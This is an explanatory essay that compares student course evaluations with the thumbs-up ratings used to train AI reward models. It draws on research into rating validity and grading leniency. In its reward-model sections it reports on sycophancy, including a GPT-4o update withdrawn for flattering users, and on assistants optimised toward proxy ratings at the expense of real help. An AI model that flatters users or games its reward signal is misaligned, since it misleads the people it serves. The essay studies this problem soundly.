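# Lessons from student course evaluations for reward models trained on user ratings

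## How course evaluations and thumbs-up training work

A course evaluation is a form on which students rate an instructor or a course, usually near the end of term and before they receive their final grades. American universities have used them since the 1920s, and most now consult them when deciding whom to hire, promote or give tenure (a permanent post). Thumbs-up feedback, which is much newer, is the positive or negative mark a user can give a single reply from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. Developers use these marks, along with other inputs, to train later versions of the assistant to write more of the kinds of replies that users rate positively.

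Course evaluations and thumbs-up marks are both recipient ratings, meaning ratings by the person who received the service. The people who collect them mainly want to know whether students learned something that lasts, or whether a reply helped. This target outcome is harder to observe than the rating. Education researchers have studied how far ratings can diverge from it for about a century, while research on AI systems trained on user ratings is only a few years old. How much of the older research applies to AI depends a good deal on how the two systems work, because they are very similar in some ways and hardly alike in others.

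### The form and the committee

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017) describe the usual procedure in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*. In the last few weeks of a course, students rate how much they agree with a series of statements, often on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Some statements cover the instructor or the course overall, and others cover particulars such as clarity, organisation, fairness or use of humour. The university averages the ratings for each statement across the students who responded, often averages those results across all the statements, and compares the class mean with the mean for the department or the whole university.

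That mean covers only the students who respond, and response rates vary widely. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *From tenure decisions to contract renewals, here's why course evaluations matter* (2018) reports that nearly 90% of students at the University of Pennsylvania fill in the form, which they must either complete or opt out of before they can see their final grades. Faculty in a survey covered by Higher Ed Dive put the response rate at 20–40% for online forms and 80% or higher for forms that aren't online.

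The University of Washington's *IASystem™ Interpreting Reports* (2015) describes a rating system based on four general items, which students rate from 0 (Very Poor) to 5 (Excellent): the course as a whole, its content, the instructor's contribution and the instructor's effectiveness. The system calculates a combined median from all the answers to the four items, so a class of thirty students yields 120 answers. It uses the median rather than the mean because ratings bunch at the top of the scale and trail off below. A report can also show a decile from 0 to 9 for each item, which ranks the class against all others in the college or institution. Because most classes are rated highly, a class that students rate "Good" can fall in a low decile. The guide recommends the combined median for "high stakes" decisions, including merit, promotion and tenure.

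An instructor's ratings can change a lot without any visible change in the teaching. In 1989, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald received his highest ratings ever at the University of Washington, for an honours seminar, and a year later he received his lowest. He recounts in *Validity Concerns and Usefulness of Student Ratings of Instruction* (1997) that the two results were eight deciles apart, or about 2.5 standard deviations, although he had taught the same course in the same way from a nearly identical syllabus. Two classes taught by one instructor can't show how common such swings are, but the experience prompted Greenwald to start studying ratings.

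Student course evaluations began with two psychologists working separately, Herman Remmers at Purdue University and Edwin Guthrie at the University of Washington. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, reports that both wanted to show teachers how students perceived their teaching, and that they intended only the teacher to see the results. But Kulik (2001), in *Student Ratings*, cites Guthrie's own 1954 writing for two original purposes, one of which was to help administrators monitor teaching quality. Guthrie warned in 1953 that it would be "a serious misuse" to accept the ratings as the "ultimate measure of merit". This fits either account, since administrators could look at the ratings without treating them as a measure of a teacher's ability. Time magazine reported that when Guthrie, by then a dean, devised a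 promotion plan at Washington, it relied on the judgement of a teacher's colleagues.

In *Academic Freedom, Tenure, and Student Evaluation of Faculty*, Haskell (1997) reports that universities increasingly used student evaluations in tenure and promotion decisions from about the 1960s. Peter Seldin's surveys of some 600 liberal-arts colleges found that 29% used student ratings to evaluate teaching in 1973, 68% in 1983 and 86% in 1993, though these figures may not hold for large research universities. In a later survey published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), 94.2% of colleges "always used" student ratings in 2010. Haskell quotes William Cashin, who directed a centre for faculty evaluation at Kansas State University, as saying that universities almost universally described evaluation as a way to help faculty improve, but almost always used it to make personnel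 decisions.

According to Kulik, one institution uses student evaluations in hiring, annual reviews, promotion, tenure, teaching awards and the assignment of teachers to courses. UT Austin's *G.6 Teaching*, part of the university's instructions for promotion files, requires tenure candidates to include full survey results and student comments for every course they taught during the probationary period. SERC (2025), an education resource centre at Carleton College, found that end-of-semester student evaluations were among the teaching materials institutions most often required in such files, and that institutions rarely required evidence from colleagues who had watched the teaching.

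Uttl and colleagues list the practical reasons defenders give for the forms before arguing that ratings barely track learning. The forms are cheap, and they give a say to students, the only people who sit through the whole course. Greenwald questioned the extent of that last advantage. In a University of Washington news release, he compared students judging their own learning to hospital patients judging their medical care. Patients know how they feel about the treatment, but the feeling may owe more to bedside manner than to medical skill.

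### From a click to a changed model

An AI assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece according to learned probabilities. The model's parameters, millions or billions of numbers that are adjusted during training, determine those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the last stages of ChatGPT's training. Developers first train the model to imitate good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model replies to sample prompts, one or more reward signals score the replies, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

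Traditionally the scores come from paid annotators who compare replies under written guidelines. The argument for using ordinary users instead resembles the argument for asking students. The service is for users, and annotators' judgements may not match their priorities. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* and give an unusually complete public account of how clicks are used to train a model. Their signal was a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot could choose by pressing and holding on a reply. The steps for a thumb are the same.

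When a user gives a reply a heart, the system stores the reply, the prompt before it and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, with the label 1. A reply without a heart gets the label 0, which in this dataset means only that the user did not react. A developer whose interface has both thumbs could instead label thumbs-down replies 0 and discard the unmarked ones. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that positive cases would not be too rare. At the natural rate, collecting 100,000 distinct hearts would take about 100 million messages.

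No user will be on hand to mark the replies that the assistant writes during training, so the developer needs a substitute. This is the reward model, a second model trained to predict ratings. Han and colleagues took a smaller language model and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single number. Call that number r(x, c), for a reply c in a conversation x. The logistic function σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) turns it into a probability p between 0 and 1, the predicted chance of a heart. With y as the true label, the training loss for one example is

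L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This is the logistic loss, or binary cross-entropy. If the user left a heart (y = 1), the loss is about 0.11 when the model predicted p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when it predicted p = 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss over all examples. Han and colleagues oversampled hearts, so p overstates the real chance of one. But oversampling inflates the odds for every reply by roughly the same factor, about 110, so it doesn't change the ranking of replies.

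The more common recipe uses pairs. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests, in which the chance that the chosen reply beats the rejected one depends only on the difference between their scores:

L = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

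When a reward model is trained on pairs of replies, adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. This matters in practice because a score combines how readily people reward any reply in the conversation with what this particular reply contributes. Both replies in a pair share the first part, so it cancels. With single marks it stays in, and the two parts can be separated only by using data from unrelated conversations. Han and colleagues noticed that users often leave a heart as they close a conversation. A reward model trained on such data can easily learn to score farewells highly, even when the hearts reflect the good mood of users who were leaving anyway. Course evaluations have the same weakness. Students in one section rarely take the same course again under a second instructor, so their ratings mix the instructor's contribution with the effects of the subject and the timetable.

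Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single ratings instead of pairs. From each pair in a public dataset of comparisons, they kept one reply at random, labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained on these single replies. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on intact pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real use. One reply in every pair had won, so every prompt had an even chance of getting a 1. The test therefore excluded raters' habit of rewarding some conversations more than others, which makes single marks hard to interpret.

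The same caution applies to the heart model's accuracy. The model scored a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. The replies come from different conversations, so some of that accuracy may come from recognising conversations where users give hearts.

Now the reward model can stand in for the user. Let π be the assistant under training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before this stage. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

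J(π) = E[ R(x, c) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the replies c that the assistant writes to them. The second is a penalty for drifting from the old version of the assistant. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x) ) over the new assistant's own replies. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the assistant favours replies that the old version would seldom have written. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalised. If training reached the exact optimum, each reply's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times e^(R/β). With β at 0.1, if one reply scores just 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7, so a small but consistent error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. The penalty is there because,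 as Lambert explains, the reward model is a proxy that at best correlates with real performance, and optimising too hard for its scores eventually makes the assistant worse.

R is seldom a single score. Developers usually combine several:

R = w1 r1 + w2 r2 + ...

where each r is one reward signal and each w its weight. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers, and describes the signals and their relative weighting as what shapes the resulting behaviour. It added thumbs data as an extra signal in April 2025, in an update to its GPT-4o model that it withdrew within days for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions of the assistant with 0, 0.1 and 0.3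 on hearts. They mixed the objectives across separate sets of prompts, so the weights governed the run as a whole and not the score of each reply.

Weights are easy to misread. Adding hearts at 0.3 to existing weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives hearts 23% of the total and reduces helpfulness from 70% to 54%, even though its weight is still 0.7. A signal's influence also depends on how much it varies. If one score typically varies by 2 points between replies and another by 0.1, equal weights give the first about twenty times the influence.

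In the Meta runs, the assistant wrote four replies to each prompt, the relevant reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring reply was used to update the assistant. One round took about 10,000 of these steps and ran for one to two days on 256 high-end chips. Before release, Han and colleagues also had the reward model score replies by ten earlier versions of the assistant to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts recorded in live tests, so it predicted hearts very well, but the correlation doesn't show whether hearts indicate that replies were helpful. Finally, randomly chosen users get the new version in a live trial while others keep the old one. If the results satisfy the developer, the new version goes out to everyone.

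### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Part | University | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Student | User |
| Who or what receives the rating | Instructor | Model |
| The rating | Form about a whole course | Mark on a single reply |
| A way to please the rater without doing the job better | A higher grade | Agreement with the user |
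| Target outcome | Lasting learning | Real help |
| What turns ratings into consequences | Promotion committee | Training process |

The table has no row for the reward model because universities have nothing like it. A promotion committee reads the ratings students gave, but the training process uses predicted ratings for replies that no user has seen. This is like judging an instructor on lectures never given by guessing how students would have rated them. Prediction errors therefore add to any problems with the ratings themselves.

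Students also fill in a course evaluation after weeks of classes, usually with some work already returned, so they have at least some evidence of whether the teaching helped them. A user can rate a reply seconds after reading it, before running the code or trying the recipe. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is more precise, because it is attached to a particular reply, while a low score on a form could refer to almost anything that happened during the term. Even so, the user may be reacting to the whole conversation.

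Even the lowest response rates that faculty reported for online forms, around 20%, are about 200 times the rate at which Meta's users left hearts. Universities also know which enrolled students did not respond. Linse (2017) defines student ratings as surveys given to enrolled students "under controlled circumstances", and a tap on a phone in the middle of a chat does not meet that definition. A developer who trains on user ratings is learning from a tiny, self-selected group of users who also chose when to give them.

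Stroebe's argument about the harm done by course evaluations starts from a possible trade of good grades for good ratings. Students need the grades for jobs and further study, and instructors need the ratings. A chatbot's agreement has no similar value outside the conversation, so a user who rewards it probably just enjoyed it or found it convincing. This makes a deliberate bargain unlikely, but it does not make the rating any more accurate. An instructor who grades generously may also have to answer to colleagues or to their own conscience, while a model faces no penalty for agreeing unless some other term in R happens to score accuracy.

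The two systems also run at different speeds. Ratings reach an instructor once a term and affect pay or tenure over years, and the instructor can ignore them. Haskell quotes one professor who rejected the idea that colleagues were "cowed" by the prospect of a poor evaluation. Training doesn't allow that kind of refusal, because it changes the model's parameters directly. Meta's round took a day or two, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A distortion that took decades to spread through a university's grading could in principle spread through an assistant in a week, though a developer can also reverse it far more quickly.

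Many users do not want to learn anything. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula may need only a formula that works, without understanding why, whereas an instructor who only handed out answers would have failed. Some users do come to learn, and for them the classroom evidence applies almost directly. For the rest, the developer has to decide what counts as help before testing whether user ratings reflect it. No single test can measure help across tasks as different as fixing a formula, writing a condolence letter and answering a question about a rash, whereas a university can give every section of a course the same exam.

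## Testing whether ratings track what they are meant to measure

Ratings are a useful measure of teaching only if students learn more from the instructors they rate highly. This is hard to check because instructors usually write and mark their own exams. If a highly rated historian's students get better grades than a poorly rated chemist's, the difference could come from the subject, the exam, the marking or the students.

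Researchers have mostly tested whether ratings track learning by comparing sections of the same large course, each taught by a different instructor. If every section takes the same final exam, they can see whether students learned more in the sections that gave higher ratings.

### One course, many instructors

Uttl and colleagues describe the ideal multisection study. Each section has a different instructor but follows the same outline, and the university assigns students to sections at random. All students fill in the same rating form at the same time, before the final exam, and then take the same exam. The researcher calculates each section's average rating and average exam score, and the correlation between the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in exam scores that ratings can account for.

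Universities rarely assign students to sections at random, and students choose them based on the timetable, their friends or the instructor's reputation. If strong students gather in one section, it will have high exam scores whoever teaches it. If strong students also give higher ratings, ratings and exam scores will be correlated for reasons unrelated to teaching. The better studies therefore predict each student's exam score from earlier grades or test scores, then measure how far above or below these predictions each section's students scored on average.

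In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 multisection studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between students' overall ratings of instructors and their achievement. He wrote that students "do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned. For decades, this correlation was the main evidence that ratings were valid. Abrami and d'Apollonia gave a corrected figure of 0.47 in 1999, and Herbert Marsh, who developed a widely used rating form, wrote in 2007 that multisection studies provided perhaps the strongest support for ratings of any research on them. Handbooks for new lecturers repeated the conclusion.

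But Cohen gave every study the same weight, and more than a third of them had ten or fewer sections. With so few sections, chance can produce almost any correlation. If ratings and learning were unrelated, about 95% of studies with five sections would find correlations anywhere between −0.88 and 0.88, so a correlation in a study of that size has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The threshold is 0.63 with ten sections, 0.36 with thirty and 0.20 with a hundred. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will report very large correlations even when the real one is zero.

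Two studies of introductory psychology that Bendig published in 1953 show how unstable correlations from such small samples are. Each covered five sections, and one found a correlation of 0.89 while the other found −0.80. The largest study that Uttl and colleagues collected, with 190 sections of microeconomics, found 0.04.

They reanalysed Cohen's data, then searched for studies themselves and found 97. To correct for the effect of small studies, they used limit meta-analysis, which estimates how the reported correlation changes as studies become more precise and extends that trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. The table gives their results for overall ratings of the instructor, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

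| Studies included | Number | Average correlation | After adjustment for small studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's data, reanalysed | 62 | 0.38 (0.30 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| All studies found | 97 | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.31) | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| Only those controlling for prior ability | 34 | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.32) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |
| The same, without two outliers | 32 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.34) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

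Uttl and colleagues concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. That conclusion depends heavily on the adjustment for missing studies in the last column. Before the adjustment, the studies that controlled for ability had an average correlation of 0.16, and two extreme results, −0.94 from eight sections and −0.75 from twelve, were pulling it down. Without those two, the average is 0.20 and its interval no longer includes zero. Such adjustments are rough, but the average was also low, at 0.08, among the studies that controlled for ability and had at least thirty sections. Individual studies still vary. One with 82 sections, published in 2012, controlled for ability and found 0.21. The true average is probably small and positive or close to zero, and very unlikely to be anywhere near 0.43.

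Asking about particular aspects of teaching doesn't seem to help. In 1989, Kenneth Feldman reported a correlation of 0.57 between learning and ratings of the instructor's preparation and organisation, the highest for any of the 31 aspects he examined. After Uttl and colleagues adjusted for small studies, the correlation fell to 0.05.

Uttl also worked on a 2019 follow-up, *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching*, which looked at who had carried out the 97 studies. In 15 of them, at least one author had ties to an organisation that sold rating forms, and the average correlation was 0.58. In the other 82 it was 0.18, and in the 43 with no known conflict it was 0.06. Marsh was among the researchers who had their own companies. Few of the articles disclosed these ties, so Uttl and colleagues had to find them in CVs and other publications.

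The data do not fully support the title. Nine of the 15 company-linked studies had eight sections or fewer, and all 15 appeared before 1981, when small studies were common. The 69 studies from before 1981 averaged 0.31, and the 28 later ones averaged 0.06. Authors with a commercial interest may have held back disappointing results, but ordinary publication bias in small studies would produce a similar pattern.

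### Following students into the next course

Even in a perfect multisection study, an instructor can raise final exam scores by drilling students on the likely questions. A better test of lasting learning is how well students do in later courses that build on the one they rated.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) measured this at the US Air Force Academy. Students there take about thirty core courses whatever their major, and the registrar assigns them to sections at random, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly across the sections. Professors teaching the same course use the same syllabus and give the same exams at the same time. In introductory calculus they also marked the exams together, with one professor grading the first question for every student and another grading the second. They could not set their own quizzes, so a generous marker had almost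 no way to raise their own students' scores.

The data covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. After calculus they had to take further courses that required it, including physics, mechanics and aeronautics, and the registrar again chose their professors. Students who had learned little calculus couldn't avoid these courses by majoring in the humanities.

Carrell and West estimated two kinds of value added for each calculus professor. Leaving out the adjustments for students' backgrounds and for differences between semesters, their model is

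calculus score = λ1 + section effect + student effect

later score = λ2 + section effect + student effect

Here λ1 is the professor's contribution to scores in calculus, and λ2 is the same professor's contribution to scores in the courses that followed. The section effect covers anything that helped or hurt a whole class. Professors differed only modestly on both measures. Having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's score by about 0.05 of a standard deviation, which in calculus was roughly 0.6% of the points in the course.

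Students gave better ratings to professors who raised their calculus scores. Carrell and West ranked professors by value added in calculus and by students' ratings of how effective they were at "facilitating my learning", and the correlation between the rankings was 0.36. The correlation was −0.31 when they used value added in later courses instead. The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

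The question about how much students had learned did no better. Professors who scored one point higher on it were 0.59 standard deviations higher in calculus value added and 0.47 lower in follow-on value added, although the second result was only weakly significant.

Carrell and West could only speculate about why. Professors saw the exam in advance, and newer ones may have stuck closely to it while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. Professors with more than three years' experience did have lower value added in calculus and higher value added in later courses. But students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder in later courses, which would make their calculus professor look better than he or she was.

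The negative correlation is also less certain than the positive one. In the underlying model, the covariance between the two kinds of value added was −0.0004, which was not statistically significant and implies a correlation of only about −0.15. Yet when Carrell and West ranked individual professors by their estimated scores on the two measures, the correlation was −0.68. The difference may arise because the model estimates both scores together from the same sections, so an error that raises one can lower the other. If so, part of the apparent penalty for lasting learning merely reflects the reward for calculus scores. Having many students does not remove this uncertainty, because the correlation is between professors. Carrell and West had ratings from 237 calculus sections and background information on 90 calculus professors.

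Their estimates also show roughly how high a multisection correlation could be. With the variance of student scores set to 1, professors accounted for 0.0028, section effects for 0.0255 and differences between individual students for 0.7012. In a section of 20 students, which was the average size, individual differences partly cancel out and contribute 0.7012 / 20, or about 0.035. The professor's share of the variance between section averages is then

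0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.0351) ≈ 0.044

A rating that perfectly measured the professor's usual contribution would therefore correlate at only √0.044, or 0.21, with the section's average exam score. If it also captured everything else that made that particular section go well, the correlation would be about 0.67. Both are far below the correlations of 0.9 in the small studies.

This is a better argument for ratings than Cohen's average. In a course like this one, a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 might be near the maximum, so a correlation that small doesn't show that ratings are useless. Professors at other universities may differ more than those at a military academy with a fixed syllabus, which would raise the maximum. The argument also doesn't explain a negative correlation with later learning.

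### Bocconi and the cost of effort

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar result at Bocconi University in Milan, a more typical setting than a military academy. They also measured teachers by how their randomly assigned students did in later courses, and the more effective teachers received lower ratings.

In an earlier version, Braga and colleagues (2011) explain that the students entered Bocconi in 1998 and that the university randomly assigned them to a new class for each compulsory course. All classes in a course followed the same syllabus and took the same exam. The researchers estimated how each of 230 classes affected its students' later grades, then removed the influence of class size, the mix of students, and teacher characteristics such as age and rank.

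In that version, a teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received ratings of overall teaching quality about 40% of a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher with average ratings down to the 29th percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the rated course received ratings 33% of a standard deviation higher. The researchers later revised these figures to about 50% and 24%. They also halved their estimate of how much teachers differ in effectiveness, from 0.174 standard deviations of later grades to 0.086. Because the revisions were so large, I wouldn't put much weight on the exact size of the effect, but its direction did not change.

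Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own students' exams, though a coordinator looked for large discrepancies between classes. The link between ratings and grades in the same course could therefore partly reflect generous marking. Generous marking is much less of a problem for later grades, which mostly came from other teachers. To check whether students with bad teachers were working harder afterwards, the researchers recalculated effectiveness while controlling for each student's earlier grades, and got similar estimates.

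To explain the result, Braga and colleagues built a model with two kinds of teaching. Real teaching helps students understand the material, but only if they put in effort. Teaching to the test consists of going over exam questions until students can answer them. Let μ be the share of real teaching, from 0 to 1. A student who puts in effort e gets the grade

x = μ h(e) + (1 − μ) x̄

where h(e) is what effort earns under real teaching, with diminishing returns, and x̄ is the grade that everyone gets from teaching to the test. Students like high grades and dislike effort, and effort costs less for students with greater ability η:

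U = x − e² / (2η)

The model assumes that students choose the effort that makes U as large as possible, and that they give higher ratings to teachers who leave them with a higher U. They don't consider what they will need next year. The best level of effort, e*, is where a little more effort adds as much to the grade as it costs:

μ h′(e*) = e* / η

More real teaching makes effort pay off better, so students work harder. To find out whether they also end up happier, differentiate U with respect to μ. At the best level of effort, a small change in e makes no difference to U, so only the direct effect remains:

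dU / dμ = h(e*) − x̄

Students therefore prefer more real teaching only if they gain more from their own effort than from drilling. More able students put in more effort, so students above a certain level of ability rate real teaching more highly, and those below it rate it lower.

In a simple example, x̄ = 10 and h(e) = e, which ignores diminishing returns and makes the best effort equal to μη. One teacher has μ = 0.5 and another has μ = 0.8. A student with η = 30 has a U of 8.75 with the first teacher and 11.6 with the second, and so rates the second higher. For a student with η = 6, U falls from 5.75 to 3.92. This student works harder for the second teacher, 4.8 units instead of 3, and still gets a lower grade. The student's lower rating of the second teacher is honest, because the term was worse, even if the work will pay off later.

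The model predicts that ratings should be less misleading in classes with more able students, and the data are consistent with this. In classes where more than about a quarter of students had entry-test scores in the top quarter of the cohort, the negative effect was about a third as large as in the full sample and was not statistically significant. Because the forms were anonymous, the researchers could compare only whole classes and couldn't show that individual able students rated more accurately. Even in these classes, the estimates do not show that better teachers got higher ratings.

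Ratings at Bocconi were also higher on warm days and lower on rainy ones. Students filled in the forms before the lecture began, so these differences could not have come from the quality of that day's lecture and probably came from the students' mood.

How far the model applies to an AI assistant depends on what the user wants. Someone learning to program may be happier with finished code than with an explanation of how to write it themselves, but may then do worse on the next exam. For someone who only wants a working formula, saving effort may be most of the help the assistant provides.

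### Running the test on thumbs-up feedback

A developer can test thumbs-up feedback in the same way, with model versions in place of instructors. It should randomly assign each user to one version for the whole study, so that it can trace later results to that version. All the versions should run at the same time. If the developer compared successive releases instead, thumbs-up ratings and quality might both rise because newer models are better, and the ratings would look valid even if users were responding to something else.

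The developer also needs an outcome that does not depend on the user's opinion. For programming, this could be whether the code passes tests that neither the user nor the assistant has seen, and whether it is still in use a month later. For studying, it could be the user's score on a quiz taken a week later without the assistant. For factual questions, experts could check the answers. The developer should collect these outcomes from a random sample of all users, including the many who never rate a response.

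The developer then calculates each version's average outcome and thumbs-up rate, and finds the correlation between the two across versions. The sample size is the number of versions, so eight versions give eight data points. Collecting more ratings makes each version's thumbs-up rate more precise but doesn't add data points.

The uncertainty is easy to work out with the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r into a number z whose error is roughly the same size whatever the true correlation:

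z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

Suppose eight versions give a correlation of 0.6. Then z is 0.693 with a standard error of 0.447, so the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.57 for z and from about −0.18 to 0.92 for the correlation. The thumbs could be an excellent guide or slightly misleading, and a hundred million more clicks on these eight versions would barely reduce that uncertainty. The developer would need about 11 versions to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from zero, and nearly a hundred for a correlation of 0.2.

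Fewer versions are enough to estimate a very strong correlation. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual hearts, for which the same formula gives an interval of about 0.80 to 0.99 with just ten versions. A similar study could test whether hearts track help by comparing them with a measure of help.

Users are much easier to find than versions. If versions differed as little as the calculus professors did, by 0.05 of a standard deviation, 20 users per version would be far too few, because only about 5% of the variation between the measured averages would come from real differences between versions. With 1,600 users per version, that share would be 80%. A large developer could reach 1,600 users in minutes, although following up each user would take longer and cost more.

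Developers, unlike universities, can also make extra versions for the test. They could change the weights in training, use models saved at different stages, or give the same model different written instructions. Dozens of nearly identical versions would add little, because they would have hardly any differences to correlate. The versions should differ in the ways that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is likely to change them, such as how readily they agree with the user or how long their replies are.

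It's tempting to avoid the problem by testing individual replies from a single version, since there are millions of them. The developer could check whether replies with a thumbs-up were correct more often than replies with a thumbs-down. This is worth doing, but it answers a different question, and the two answers can conflict. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Version A | Version B |
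|---|---|---|
| Replies that are correct | 80% | 70% |
| Correct replies that users like | 60% | 75% |
| Incorrect replies that users like | 40% | 60% |
| All replies that users like | 56% | 70.5% |

Within each version, users prefer correct replies. But version B is more charming, so users like its replies more often even though more of them are wrong. A test comparing replies within each version would show that thumbs ratings track correctness, but a developer who then used those ratings to choose between versions would release the worse one. Training on the ratings can lead to the same error. It starts from differences between replies but gradually produces a new version, which users may like for reasons that rarely applied to the old replies.

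Testing individual replies is also difficult because different users ask different questions. People with easy questions may get correct answers and be in a good mood, so correct answers would get more thumbs-ups even if nobody could judge them. The developer can avoid this by generating two replies to the same prompt, checking both for correctness, and choosing at random which one the user sees. Over many prompts, this shows whether a correct reply makes a thumbs-up more likely.

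### Comparing users' impressions with measured results

The best-known comparison of AI users' impressions with what actually happened is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for each one the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

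The programmers were wrong about whether AI sped them up, even though they were experts working on familiar code and were being timed. Beforehand, they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool has helped them, but it did not test whether ratings are valid. If users overestimate every version of an assistant by the same amount, their ratings can still rank the versions correctly, and the trial did not compare a range of versions. The programmers were also estimating the time they had saved over many tasks, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a reaction to one reply. Some may also have liked the tools because they made the work less tiring, which is a real benefit that completion times don't measure.

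The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported results from a second round with newer tools. Programmers returning from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and those may have been the tasks where AI helped most. A test of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would mostly avoid this problem, since every user would have an assistant and only the version would differ.

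## Lenient grading and agreeable answers

Students who expect high grades tend to give high ratings, as researchers on both sides of the debate over course evaluations accept. Good teaching could produce this correlation, because a good teacher's students should learn more and earn better grades. The researchers disagree about how much of it comes from good teaching and how much from grading leniency, which means giving higher grades than the same work would earn elsewhere. If leniency matters, instructors can raise their ratings without teaching any better. Developers who train on thumbs-up feedback face a similar question about replies that agree with the user.

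### Five explanations for one correlation

Greenwald and Gillmore (1997) tried to settle the dispute in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, using data from the University of Washington. They had forms from at least 200 courses in each of three terms, but only from instructors who had volunteered to use a new version of the form. The link between expected grades and ratings averaged 0.45, on the same scale as a correlation.

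They considered five explanations. The most favourable to ratings is that effective teachers help students learn more, which raises both grades and ratings. Two others concern students' motivation. Some students may be keen on studying in general, so they do well everywhere and appreciate their instructors, while others may be keen on one particular course. In the last two, grades affect ratings directly. According to the attribution theory, students take credit for a good grade and blame a bad one on poor teaching. According to the leniency theory, students like instructors who grade generously and rate them well in return, just as people tend to like anyone who praises them more than they expected.

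To choose between these explanations, Greenwald and Gillmore looked for patterns that only some of them could explain. Within a single class, students who expected better grades gave better ratings. They all had the same instructor, so the instructor's skill can't account for the difference. Ratings also depended less on the grade itself than on how it compared with the student's usual grades, which is hard to explain if some students are simply keen on everything.

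The strangest pattern came from three questions that about 100 instructors agreed to add to their forms, on the legibility of their handwriting, the audibility of their voice and the quality of the classroom facilities. Students who expected higher grades gave higher ratings on all three than their classmates did, although they shared the same facilities. Keen students may sit near the front, where they can see and hear better, but that wouldn't explain their higher ratings of the facilities. When Greenwald and Gillmore compared whole classes, they found no link between grades and these ratings.

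Students also reported working harder in courses where they expected lower grades. If high grades came from keen students, or from teachers who got more work out of them, we would expect students to work harder in courses where they expected higher grades. Strict grading is a simple explanation, since students may work hard to avoid a very low grade.

The table shows which patterns each theory can explain, in Greenwald and Gillmore's judgement.

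| Theory | Link within a class | Relative grade matters more | Link with handwriting, voice and facilities | More work where grades are lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective teaching | No | No | No | No |
| General motivation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Motivation for one course | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Leniency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They concluded that leniency raises ratings. Their highest estimate of the effect was about 0.50. At that size, an instructor whose grading moved from one standard deviation below the university average to one above it could expect ratings to rise by one standard deviation, for example from the 31st percentile to the 69th. Gillmore said in a University of Washington news release that, other things being equal, "a professor can get higher ratings by giving higher grades".

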